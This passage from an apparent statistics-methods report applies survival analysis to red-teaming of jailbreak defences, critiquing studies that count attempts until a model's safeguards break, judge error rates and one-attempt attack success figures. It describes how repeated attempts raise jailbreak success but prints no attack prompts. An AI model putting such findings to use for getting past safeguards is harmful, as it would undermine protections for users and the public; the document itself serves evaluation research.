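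Random assignment removes that doubt. Suppose that after 46 hours the testers bring in fresh attackers from the same pool of recruits, and draw new requests from the original source. They then assign fresh and experienced attackers at random to the new requests and to the ones still unbroken. (For the comparison to be fair, the experienced group has to include everyone who started, not only those who wanted to go on.) If learning and selection have cancelled as in the gamma example, the hazards per hour will be:

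| | Requests still unbroken | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attackers | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Experienced attackers | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The difference between rows within a column is the effect of learning, and the difference between columns within a row is the effect of selection. Each effect is a factor of ten. Without either, all four cells would be 0.05. Testing on new requests measures only learning that transfers, so an attacker who has mainly learned how to word one particular request will do better in the left column than in the right.

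The same approach can correct a misleading hazard ratio. In the two-group example, testers could take the requests still unbroken under the defence before attempt 11, choose half at random, and attack that half with the defence switched off. The hazard would be about 0.060 for that half and 0.030 for the half still defended, which gives the true ratio of 0.50. If attackers learn, testers would also need to randomise who attacks which half. This is expensive with human red-teamers, because they can't unlearn what they have found, so each fresh attacker has to be a new person.

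## Theory: comparing two defences when the hazard ratio is not constant

Suppose red-teamers attack two new defences, again called A and B, and time is measured in working hours. Defence A has a hazard of 0.02 breaks per hour for the first 20 hours. By then the attackers have worked out how it operates, and its hazard jumps to 0.20. Defence B has a hazard of 0.05 throughout. The hazard ratio of A to B is therefore 0.4 for the first 20 hours and 4 afterwards.

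The survival functions are

$$S_A(t)=\begin{cases}e^{-0.02t} & t\le 20\\ e^{-0.4-0.2(t-20)} & t>20\end{cases}\qquad S_B(t)=e^{-0.05t}$$

After 20 hours, 67% of the sessions against A are still unbroken, compared with 37% of those against B. The curves cross at 24 hours, when both are at 30%. By 40 hours, only 1% of the sessions against A are unbroken, compared with 14% for B. A is better against an attacker who will work for 15 hours, but B is better against one who will work for 35.

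### The Cox model

The usual way to estimate a hazard ratio comes from Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*. His model gives session *i* the hazard

$$\lambda_i(t)=\lambda_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a session against A and 0 for one against B. The baseline $\lambda_0(t)$, here the hazard under B, can have any shape. The hazard ratio is $\theta=e^{\beta}$, and the model assumes that it is the same at every *t*.

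Cox found a way to estimate θ without estimating the baseline. Suppose six sessions against A and four against B are still unbroken at the moment when one of the ten breaks. Each A session has θ times the hazard of each B session, so the probability that the break was in an A session is 6θ/(6θ + 4). The baseline cancels out. Multiplying these probabilities over all the breaks gives what statisticians now call the partial likelihood:

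$$L(\theta)=\prod_{\text{breaks } i}\frac{\theta^{x_i}}{\theta\,n_A(t_i)+n_B(t_i)}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of sessions still running and unbroken just before the break. The estimate is the value of θ that maximises *L*. A censored session counts in the denominators until it stops.

This formula depends only on the order of the breaks, so stretching or squeezing the time scale doesn't change the result. If all attackers made attempts at the same steady rate, the ratio would be the same in hours as in attempts. But if one defence slows attackers down more than the other, the order of the breaks in hours can differ from their order in attempts, and so can the ratios.

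### One ratio from changing hazards

The partial likelihood still produces a number when the true ratio changes. Fay, Follmann and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators*, give the equation for the value it approaches in large samples, if every unbroken session runs until testing stops at time τ. With equal numbers of sessions against A and B, it is

$$\theta=\frac{\int_0^{\tau}w(t)\,\lambda_A(t)\,dt}{\int_0^{\tau}w(t)\,\lambda_B(t)\,dt},\qquad w(t)=\frac{S_A(t)\,S_B(t)}{\theta S_A(t)+S_B(t)}$$

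The Cox ratio is thus a ratio of weighted average hazards. The weights are largest early, when most sessions are unbroken. They also depend on θ itself, so we have to solve the equation numerically. For A and B, the solution depends heavily on when testing stops.

| Testing stops at | Still unbroken: A / B | Cox hazard ratio | RMST in hours: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 67% / 37% | 0.40 | 16.5 / 12.6 |
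| 24 hours | 30% / 30% | 0.75 | 18.3 / 14.0 |
| 30 hours | 9% / 22% | 0.99 | 19.4 / 15.5 |
| 40 hours | 1% / 14% | 1.10 | 19.8 / 17.3 |

One team could correctly report that A cuts the hazard by 60%, a second that the defences are equivalent, and a third that A is 10% worse. Running more sessions wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because these figures contain no sampling error. *The Role of Occlusion* (2022) makes the same point about cancer trials, where ending a study early can change the quantity being estimated as well as the precision of the estimate.

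Testers who leave early also shift the estimate, even if their reasons have nothing to do with the defence. If 5% of the remaining testers left every hour, the 40-hour ratio would fall from 1.10 to about 0.72, because fewer sessions would reach the hours in which A is weak. The shift is often smaller. In a simulation in *The causal interpretation of acceleration factors* (2024), censoring moved the Cox ratio from 0.49 to 0.45. Because of selection, both were well above the true individual ratio of one third.

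Statisticians have proposed other averages that don't depend on who leaves early. Fay and colleagues suggest the ratio of cumulative hazards, $\ln S_A(\tau)/\ln S_B(\tau)$, which is 2.2 for A and B at 40 hours. *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards* (2026) recommends the average hazard, which is the probability of a break by τ divided by the average unbroken time up to τ. At 40 hours this is 0.050 breaks per hour for both defences, a ratio of 1.00. A third option is an average hazard ratio with weights $S_A(t)S_B(t)$, which is 0.70 for A and B. Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025) included it in a large simulation study in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*.

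So these averages favour B, neither and A respectively. Most of A's cumulative hazard comes after hour 20, when few sessions are left, while the 0.70 figure gives more weight to the early hours. The 0.70 is the odds that A breaks before B if one session against each starts at the same time. A breaks first 41% of the time and B 59%, and 41/59 is 0.70. (Klinglmüller and colleagues print this fraction upside down.) All three averages depend on the horizon.

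### Why the log-rank test can miss the difference

The log-rank test is the standard test of whether two survival curves differ. At each break it compares what happened with what would be expected if the defences were identical. With six A sessions and four B sessions running, the expected number of A breaks is 0.6. Adding up over all breaks gives

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-e_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i(1-e_i)}},\qquad e_i=\frac{n_A(t_i)}{n_A(t_i)+n_B(t_i)}$$

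If the defences are identical, *Z* approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time. Cox derived the same statistic as a test of θ = 1 in his model. *The log-rank Test Assumes More Than the Cox Model* (2024) uses this equivalence to argue that, contrary to common belief, the log-rank test assumes proportional hazards. Without that assumption, the test keeps its 5% error rate for identical defences but loses power, the chance of detecting a real difference.

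With 100 sessions against each defence, A would typically have 21 fewer breaks than expected in the first 20 hours and 26 more than expected in the next 20. Over the full 40 hours, A would have only about 4 more breaks than expected, giving a *Z* of 0.6. In the same campaign, *Z* would typically have been −4.4 at 20 hours, strongly favouring A, and −0.1 at 30 hours. The testers would need about 1,900 sessions per defence for an 80% chance of a significant result at 40 hours. *Cautionary tales of survival analysis* warns that crossing hazards can bring the log-rank statistic close to zero and wrongly suggest that a treatment has no effect.

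### Checking whether hazards are proportional

The simplest check is a plot. If the hazard ratio is always θ, then

$$\ln[-\ln S_A(t)]=\ln\theta+\ln[-\ln S_B(t)]$$

so plotting both sides against the logarithm of time should give two parallel curves. For A and B, the vertical gap is −0.92 up to hour 20. The curves then converge, cross at hour 24, and are 0.79 apart in the other direction by hour 40. Up to hour 20 they are perfectly parallel, so a team that stopped there would see no warning of what was coming.

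Schoenfeld residuals are a more sensitive tool. The residual at each break is the observed $x_i$ minus the value the fitted Cox model predicts:

$$r_i=x_i-\frac{\hat\theta\, n_A(t_i)}{\hat\theta\, n_A(t_i)+n_B(t_i)}$$

With six A sessions, four B sessions and an estimated ratio of 1, a break in an A session has a residual of +0.4 and a break in a B session has a residual of −0.6. If hazards are proportional, the residuals average about zero at every stage. For A and B, they would be mostly negative before hour 20 and mostly positive after it. The Grambsch–Therneau test checks whether the scaled residuals correlate with time. Li and colleagues used tests on Schoenfeld residuals in their study of chatbots under pressure from users, and found clear violations of proportional hazards. The effect of an abrupt change between one user prompt and the next was not constant over the conversation.

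A non-significant result in a small campaign is weak evidence that hazards are proportional. Suppose each defence gets ten sessions, all run to 40 hours unless they break. Typically only two or three breaks against B would come after hour 20. By a rough calculation, a test that compares the hazard ratio before and after that hour would detect the tenfold change in about 60% of such campaigns. It would detect a doubling, from 0.4 to 0.8, in only about 10%, and would need some 190 sessions per defence to detect it 80% of the time. Real campaigns can have even fewer breaks. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found seven high-risk vulnerabilities across two systems. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* cautions that a large p-value doesn't verify proportionality, particularly in small datasets.

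Statisticians disagree about whether to test for proportional hazards. Stensrud and Hernán (*Why Test for Proportional Hazards?*, 2020) argue that the tests are unnecessary because hazards in medical studies are rarely proportional. They say readers should interpret the Cox ratio as a weighted average. Sjölander and Dickman (*Why test for proportional hazards—or any other model assumptions?*, 2024) reply that no statistical assumption is exactly true, so tests on a large enough sample will reject all of them. They think analysts should check whether hazards are approximately proportional. In their example, a treatment that raises risk by 80% at first and 90% later could have a steady hazard ratio, because the growing effect offsets selection.

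*Combined test versus logrank/Cox test in 50 randomised trials* found that 36 of the 50 medical trials reported no such check. For jailbreak defences, Stensrud and Hernán's starting point seems better, since attackers learn and there is no reason to expect them to learn at the same pace against every defence. It would be safer to plan for a changing hazard ratio than to wait for a test to detect one.

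### Survival at fixed times and average unbroken time

The most direct alternative is the risk measure introduced earlier, taken at a time chosen in advance. For A and B it is

$$\Delta(t)=S_A(t)-S_B(t)$$

The difference between the two survival curves at *t* hours shows how many more attackers one defence would stop than the other if every attacker worked for *t* hours. It is 30 percentage points in favour of A at 20 hours, zero at 24, and 12 points in favour of B at 40. This measure is easy to explain and needs no assumption about hazards, but it ignores when the jailbreaks before *t* happened. At 24 hours the two defences look identical, although attackers have had successful jailbreaks against B for much longer on average. Estimates at late times are also unreliable when few sessions are still running.

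Restricted mean survival time (RMST) takes the path into account:

$$\mathrm{RMST}(L)=\int_0^L S(t)\,dt$$

Royston and Parmar (2013) proposed restricted mean survival time as an alternative to the hazard ratio for designing and analysing trials. This measure suits a developer who will replace a defence after *L* hours of attack and wants to know how many of those hours the defence will remain unbroken on average. For *L* = 40, this average is 19.8 hours for A and 17.3 hours for B. A's average is 2.5 hours higher, even though B has 11 times as many unbroken sessions at the end, because A built up a large lead before the curves crossed.

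That lead depends on the horizon, *L*. It is 3.8 hours at *L* = 20, peaks at 4.4 hours where the curves cross, and then shrinks. Beyond about 96 hours, B leads by up to ten minutes. The estimate is also noisy. With 100 sessions per defence, a typical 95% interval for the difference at *L* = 40 would run from −0.6 to 5.6 hours, so this campaign would probably not show that A is better, even on the measure where A leads.

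Klinglmüller and colleagues had the same problem when they reconstructed data from a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab in 419 patients. Nivolumab did worse at first and the survival curves crossed after about five months, but the Cox hazard ratio of 0.77 doesn't reflect that early disadvantage. The difference in RMST was −0.18 months over the first six months and +0.41 months over the first twelve, and neither was statistically significant. Survival at twelve months was 12 percentage points higher with nivolumab, and this difference was significant.

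### Hazard ratios for each period

Analysts can also estimate a separate hazard ratio for each period. If hazards are constant within period *j*, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_j=\frac{d_{Aj}/Y_{Aj}}{d_{Bj}/Y_{Bj}}$$

where *d* is the number of breaks in the period and *Y* is the total number of hours that unbroken sessions spent under attack. With 100 sessions per defence and a cut at 20 hours, this would typically give 0.4 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.61) and then 4 (2.5 to 6.4). No other summary describes the change so clearly, and it would tell the developer to replace A before the attackers reach hour 20.

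The cut has to be in the right place, because cutting at 24 hours instead would make the first ratio 0.76 and hide most of A's early strength. Selection as well as learning can affect the second ratio.

Cox suggested a smoother version, in which the ratio is $\psi e^{\gamma t}$ and γ measures how fast its logarithm changes. A nonzero γ is evidence against proportionality. But this version spreads a sudden jump over the whole test, which could lead a developer to think that A had been weakening from the start. Distinguishing a steady change from a sudden jump takes a lot of data. *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model* cites work by Therneau and Grambsch on a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the treatment effect. In that trial, the residual test could detect that the ratio was changing, but not whether it rose steadily or in one step.

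### Weighted tests and MaxCombo

A weighted log-rank test multiplies each term in the log-rank sum by a weight. The most common family of weights is

$$w(t)=\hat S(t^-)^{\rho}\,\bigl[1-\hat S(t^-)\bigr]^{\gamma}$$

where $\hat S(t^-)$ is the share of all sessions, against both defences, estimated to be unbroken just before *t*. Setting ρ = 1 and γ = 0 emphasises early breaks, ρ = 0 and γ = 1 emphasises late ones, and two zeros give the ordinary test. The question becomes whether the hazards differ in the part of the test that the weights emphasise. For 100 sessions per defence run to 40 hours, typical results would be:

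| Test | *Z* (negative favours A) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Early-weighted | −2.2 | 0.03 |
| Unweighted | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Late-weighted | 3.8 | 0.0001 |
| Modestly weighted, with weights rising until hour 20 | 1.8 | 0.07 |

The same data can thus give a significant result for A, a significant result for B, or neither.

The MaxCombo test runs several log-rank tests with different weightings and uses the largest statistic. *Gone with the Record* (2022) explains that the tests are correlated because they share data, so the threshold for significance comes from their estimated covariance matrix. For A and B, the late-weighted statistic would be the largest, and a two-sided MaxCombo test would reject equality. In Klinglmüller and colleagues' simulations of 10,608 scenarios, MaxCombo was never far behind the most powerful test. The ordinary log-rank test was among the most powerful in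 most scenarios, and weighting helped considerably in about a fifth. However, their simulated trials had 300 to 1,500 patients, and most red-team campaigns have far fewer sessions.

MaxCombo gives a p-value but no estimate of how much better one defence is. It can also favour the wrong defence, because a lower hazard late on may not make up for a higher hazard earlier. Suppose the testers stop at 24 hours. At every moment up to then, sessions against B were more likely to have been broken than sessions against A, but the late-weighted test favours B because its hazard is lower in the last four hours. With 1,500 sessions per defence, the test's *Z* would be about 2.8.

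The modestly weighted test is a compromise that avoids this error. Its weights are

$$w(t)=\frac{1}{\max\{\hat S(t^-),\,\hat S(t^*)\}}$$

so they rise from 1 until a chosen time *t*\* and then stay constant. A significant result in favour of a defence then supports the conclusion that its survival curve is higher at some point, which is not true of weighted tests in general. At 24 hours, with *t*\* = 20, this test still favours A. Its weakness is an early benefit that fades, which is exactly what A provides. *Robust modestly weighted log-rank tests* (2024) therefore proposes using the larger of the ordinary and modestly weighted statistics. It also notes that MaxCombo has been slow to catch on.

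### "Takes k times longer"

Accelerated failure time (AFT) models compare times directly. They assume that one defence stretches every break time by the same factor *k*:

$$S_A(t)=S_B(t/k),\qquad \ln T=\mu+x\ln k+\sigma\varepsilon$$

Here μ sets the typical time under B, σ sets the spread, and ε is random variation from a chosen distribution. A result such as *k* = 3 means that attackers take three times as long to break A as to break B, which is much easier to understand than a hazard ratio. In the set-up of *The causal interpretation of acceleration factors*, unmeasured differences between individuals and censoring both change the Cox ratio but not an acceleration factor like *k*.

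No single *k* fits A and B. Attackers need 5.3 hours to break 10% of the sessions against A and 2.1 hours against B, so *k* is 2.5. For half of the sessions, the times are 21.5 and 13.9 hours (*k* = 1.5), and for 90% they are 29.5 and 46.1 hours (*k* = 0.64). An AFT model with a constant baseline hazard, fitted to the 40-hour test, would give *k* = 1.00, which implies that the defences are interchangeable. Any standard AFT model will fail here because the survival curves for A and B cross, and stretching a survival curve along the time axis can't make it cross the original.

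The choice of distribution can also bias the comparison. In Klinglmüller and colleagues' scenarios with crossing hazards, fitting a separate Weibull distribution (a common choice whose hazard steadily rises or falls) to each group biased the estimated difference in median survival by an average of −32% to +44%. Larger samples made this bias worse.

Li and colleagues report a lower average squared error of predicted survival for AFT models than for Cox models (about 0.18 against 0.34), but the comparison may not be fair. The AFT models used summaries of each conversation, including the total change in the user's prompts, which is larger in longer conversations. The models may therefore have predicted how long a conversation would last from data that already reflected its length. One model's error of 0.000 at the final turn also suggests a flaw in the comparison.

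### When the clock counts attempts

Attempts come in whole numbers, and many requests can break on the same one. The partial likelihood above assumes that breaks happen one at a time. Cox thought a simple adjustment was enough for a few ties, and for many he proposed a logistic model:

$$\ln\frac{h(k\mid x)}{1-h(k\mid x)}=\alpha_k+\beta x$$

The term $\alpha_k$ sets the hazard at attempt *k* under B, and A multiplies the odds of a break at each attempt by $e^{\beta}$. To fit the model, analysts make one row of data for every attempt at a request that was still unbroken, then run an ordinary logistic regression. Adding a term $\gamma xk$ lets the effect of the defence change as attempts accumulate. If each attacker in the A and B example made one attempt an hour, the odds ratio would be 0.39 for the first 20 attempts and 4.3 afterwards.

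Odds ratios depend on how much work goes into an attempt. If each attempt took ten hours, the same two defences would have odds ratios of 0.34 and 9.8. Replacing the left-hand side with $\ln[-\ln(1-h)]$ gives the original ratios of 0.4 and 4 in both cases. A separate $\alpha_k$ for every attempt is practical for ten attempts but not for 10,000, so longer tests need a smooth curve for $\alpha_k$. An incorrect curve can bias the estimate for the defence, especially if one defence has lost most of its requests early and the other has not.

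### Choosing the horizon or test after seeing the data

All of these alternatives involve choices, and for A and B the choices determine which defence wins. A's developer could report RMST up to 24 hours, and B's developer could report survival at 33 hours, where B has its largest lead, 14 points. Choosing after seeing the results also produces false positives. If two defences are identical and every session runs until the defence breaks, analysts who run both the early- and late-weighted tests and report the smaller p-value will find a "significant" difference about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

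There is a case for letting the data determine the horizon, at least with RMST. Klinglmüller and colleagues cite a proof by Tian and colleagues that the usual confidence intervals remain valid under mild conditions when the horizon depends on the data, for instance when it is the longest follow-up observed. But they point out that the quantity being estimated then becomes random, and they prefer a fixed horizon for trials meant to confirm an effect. *Performance of Restricted Mean Survival Time Based Methods and Traditional Survival Methods* acknowledges that its choice of horizon determined both the size of the difference and whether it was significant. A data-dependent horizon has a further problem in red-teaming, because testers may keep going for longer against a defence that seems close to breaking, so the longest session could depend on the defences being compared.

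Some methods make the choice of measure less important. *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* (Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen, 2022) compares RMST across a range of horizons, which would show A's lead growing and then shrinking. *Simultaneous inference procedures for the comparison of multiple characteristics* tests several summaries together and corrects for how many are tested. MaxCombo does the same for several weightings. These methods give wider intervals or stricter thresholds than a single measure chosen correctly in advance.

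Researchers can legitimately change an analysis plan before the final data arrive. *UKCTOCS update* describes a British trial of ovarian cancer screening whose researchers replaced their main statistical test because they expected the benefit to be delayed. They wrote the new test into the plan in February 2020, four months before the cut-off date for follow-up, and an independent committee endorsed it.

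A red team could choose a horizon in the same way, based on how long a realistic attacker would work or how soon the developer could replace the defence. If the curves then cross at an unexpected point, the team can still report what it found there, but it needs new sessions to test that finding fairly.

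## Experiments that count attempts until the first success

Few experiments record when a model or defence first breaks, and most of those that do measure this in attempts. Attempts are easy to automate, and they continue on each request until one succeeds or they reach a limit that is the same for all requests, which keeps the censoring simple. Most of these experiments compare models that have their standard safety training rather than comparing defences, but the same statistics apply.

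### Ten repeats of the same prompt

Topol took 60 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection for testing refusals, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Three small open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters received each prompt, word for word, until they broke or had withstood ten attempts. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, graded every reply on a five-level scale. The top two levels, usable steps towards the harmful goal and full compliance, counted as a break. The survival estimates correspond to these counts:

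| Model | Prompts broken within 5 attempts | Within 10 attempts | Survival at 10 | Printed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.90 | 2 |
| Qwen3 | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0.93 | 6 |

Log-rank tests show a significant difference between Phi-3 and both other models (p < 0.0001), but no significant difference between Llama and Qwen (p = 0.48). The results by category are less reliable. Topol ran nine comparisons and found four significant differences. One was between Llama and Qwen on general harm, where jailbreaks succeeded on four of 20 prompts for Llama and none for Qwen (p = 0.037). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives p = 0.11.

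The reported medians cover only the prompts that broke, so Phi-3 and Llama both have a median of two attempts even though Phi-3 broke on five times as many prompts. Across all 60 prompts, Phi-3's median is somewhere between the sixth and tenth attempts, and the other two models have no median within the test. Llama's reported median of seven attempts on misinformation comes from the only one of 20 prompts that broke.

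Topol describes Phi-3's hazard as decreasing and Llama's and Qwen's as largely constant. Phi-3's hazard fell from an average of about 11% per attempt over the first five attempts to about 3% over the next five, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. Llama had only six breaks and Qwen four, too few to tell whether their hazards were constant. Llama's average hazard fell proportionately more than Phi-3's, from 1.7% to 0.4%, but the 0.4% comes from one break.

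The paper interprets Phi-3's high early hazard as "a critical window where safety guardrails weaken", and suggests extra monitoring or resetting the conversation during that window. But if every attempt starts a fresh conversation, as the protocol seems to specify, earlier attempts can't affect later ones, so any one prompt is as likely to succeed on the tenth attempt as on the first.

Differences between prompts could produce the whole decline, as in the Beta model described earlier. With *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.9, that model predicts that 34.2 of the 60 prompts would survive five attempts and 29.1 would survive ten. The actual numbers were 34 and 29. Two parameters can nearly always match two numbers, so this fit doesn't prove the explanation, but it shows that the data can be explained without any weakening of guardrails. Some of the differences are between categories. Within five attempts,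 Phi-3 broke on 15 of the 20 misinformation prompts but on only four of the 20 about illegal activities.

The misreading leads to Topol's mistaken suggestion that a model with a high ASR and a rapidly falling hazard, such as Phi-3, may be suitable for brief, monitored interactions. When the hazard is highest at the start, brief interactions carry the most risk per attempt. Phi-3 had the lowest survival curve throughout, so it is the worst of the three models for both short and long use.

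Topol also suggests that red teams could save computation by looking for prompts with a high early hazard instead of making thousands of attempts. That would find the easy prompts quickly, but it wouldn't show how many of the others a persistent attacker could break. With the Beta parameters above, about 12 of the 29 prompts that withstood ten attempts would break by the hundredth.

The paper reports no check of the proportional hazards assumption. The counts imply that the hazard ratio of Phi-3 to Qwen was about 17 over the first five attempts and 4.5 over the next five. Qwen broke only twice in each period, so the change could easily be due to chance.

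### How judge errors add up

All these counts depend on the judge. Topol tested it on 749 harmful cases that people had labelled. The judge agreed with the human label in 76.5% of them, disagreed in 17.1% and gave an inconclusive grade in the rest.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on a one-attempt ASR. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of failures that it labels as successes. Then

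$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have an α of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other. From these figures, the TPR and FPR work out to 76% and 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Judges can also disagree about which model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave them 64% and 36% respectively.

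The formula extends to repeated attempts. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge reports at least one success in *K* attempts with probability

$$1-(1-q)^K,\qquad q=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

For a request that never breaks, *q* is the false-positive rate. If that rate is 2%, the chance of at least one false break is 18% in 10 harmless replies and 64% in 50. Missed successes matter less, because an attacker who has succeeded once will probably succeed again. Suppose *p* is 5% and the judge misses 30% of successes but makes no other errors. The measured ASR after 50 attempts is 83%, not far below the true 92%.

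Judge errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge that misreads one kind of refusal will probably misread it every time, so false breaks will cluster on the requests that tend to produce that kind of refusal. Fewer requests would then have a false break than the formula predicts.

Even a low false-positive rate in the judge could account for all the breaks of Qwen and Llama, the two stronger models in Topol's experiment. The judge flagged four of Qwen's roughly 580 replies, which a false-positive rate of 0.7% would be enough to produce. A rate of 1.1% would produce all six of Llama's breaks, but Phi-3's 31 would require a rate of about 8%. The paper doesn't report a manual check of the 41 flagged replies, although one person could probably read them all in an afternoon. Without that check, we can't rule out that Llama and Qwen never broke.

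### Repetition as a baseline

When an attack gets many attempts, much of its success may come from the number of attempts alone. Chouldechova and colleagues examined this possibility for Generation Exploitation, which seemed to beat GCG but used 392 replies per request, eight from each of 49 sampling settings, while GCG used one. GCG had produced 500 candidate attacks for each request, so a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of them and counted a success if any worked.

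Generation Exploitation concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% at almost all settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies varied much more and rose with the temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

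The average risk had hardly changed, but it was distributed differently across requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, while others went from practically no risk to a small one. A small risk per attempt adds up over many attempts. For any given average risk, the attack success rate over repeated attempts is highest when all requests have the same risk.

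An earlier study had allowed each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but had sent the unmodified requests only once. To compare the methods with plain repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best method scored 88% on this model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, a method that scores below 60% with 50 attempts hasn't been shown to add anything to repetition.

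The 83% probably overstates how often the model's safeguards failed. Many of the 160 requests are barely harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues think that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. There is little reason to refuse such requests, so they tend to succeed on the first attempt. In a survival analysis, they would make the hazard fall more steeply. The judge also scores fifty replies per request, which gives it many chances to wrongly count one as a success.

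Researchers sometimes use the same name for success rates they calculate differently. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attack templates works, and others use it for the share on which the single best template works. If two templates each work on a different half of the requests, the Top-1 success rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Only the second shows whether there is a universal jailbreak.

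### What a one-attempt rate leaves open

The best current figures for leading models cover only one attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 54 models in its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The attacks include single prompts and longer conversations, and the headline figure is the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. In early December 2026, the chemical figures were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The biological figures were higher, at 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2% respectively.

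How often a persistent attacker would succeed at these rates depends on how the risk is distributed. The table shows what the ASR would be after 50 attempts at each chemical request under three assumptions. The middle assumption uses a Beta distribution with *a* = 0.4, the value in Feng and colleagues' simulation.

| Model | One attempt | 50 attempts, if the same few requests always fail | 50 attempts, Beta distribution | 50 attempts, if all requests have equal risk |
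|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 1.4% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 2.3% | 43% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 5.7% | 58% | 95% |

The one-attempt rates don't even determine which model is safer against repeated attempts. If Astra's risk were spread evenly across requests and Neon's were concentrated in a few, Astra's ASR after 50 attempts would be 51% and Neon's would be 5.7%. Counting successes for each request over a few dozen attempts would considerably narrow the range of possible ASRs after 50 attempts.

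It also matters whether the variation is between requests or between attacks. If one attack in 70 works on every request and the others never work, the one-attempt rate is again about 1.4%, but an attacker who tries all 70 will succeed on every request.

A one-attempt rate is more informative about attackers who keep changing their request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies the chance that at least one of many queries to a deployed model produces a dangerous output, which matters when a single failure could be catastrophic. If an attacker makes one attempt at each of 50 requests drawn at random from the same source as the test, a 1.4% rate gives a 51% chance of at least one break, whether the risk is spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. How the risk is distributed does matter for attackers who want the answer to one particular request.

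### A lower bound for each prompt

Davidov and colleagues try to predict how long individual prompts will last. Their method takes the text of a new prompt *X* and predicts a number of replies *L*(*X*) that the model will probably give before an unsafe one. If *T* is the number of the first unsafe reply, the aim is

$$\Pr\bigl(T\ge L(X)\bigr)\ge 0.9$$

This is a cautious prediction. If each reply to a prompt has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe reply takes 1,000 attempts on average, but there is a 10% chance of one within about 105 attempts. The largest safe value of *L* for that prompt is therefore about 105.

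A regression model first learns to predict the quantiles of *T* from the text of the prompts. Davidov and colleagues then use separate prompts to correct its predictions. Before sampling any replies, they decide at random whether to test each of these prompts. A prompt they select gets as many replies as a chosen quantile of its predicted *T*, up to a cap, and the others get none. They estimate the error rate at each quantile level τ as

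$$\hat\alpha(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[T_i<\hat q_\tau(X_i)\le C_i\bigr]$$

Here $\hat q_\tau(X_i)$ is the predicted quantile, $C_i$ is the number of replies allowed, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that prompt *i* is tested. Dividing by $\pi_i$ weights the tested prompts so that they also represent the untested ones. The method then raises τ as long as the estimated error rate stays within 10%. Large weights make the estimate unstable, so Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities $\pi_i$ to keep the average weight as low as their budget allows.

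They tested the method on 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, completed each sentence from its first half, and a classifier labelled the roughly 30 million completions as toxic or not. The corrected bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget. The uncorrected bounds were too cautious on these data but too optimistic in a simulation, so the regression model isn't reliable without the correction. The experiment had no attacker, and it measured toxic completions rather than jailbreaks.

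The formal guarantee is weaker than 90%. With confidence 1 − δ, the guaranteed coverage falls short of the target by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where γ is the largest weight. For 95% confidence, the nearly 20,000 prompts that Davidov and colleagues used for correction would guarantee about 87% coverage if no weight exceeded 1, and only 72% if the largest weight were 10. A red team with 200 prompts would have a guarantee of 58% at best. Actual coverage can be much closer to 90%, as it was in the experiment.

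The 90% coverage is also an average over all prompts. The bound could hold for all of the easiest 80% of prompts but only half of the rest. A developer therefore can't pick the prompts with the highest bounds and assume 90% coverage among them. Attackers create a similar problem because they choose their own prompts and will favour those for which the bound fails.

### Hazard ratios with a changing attack

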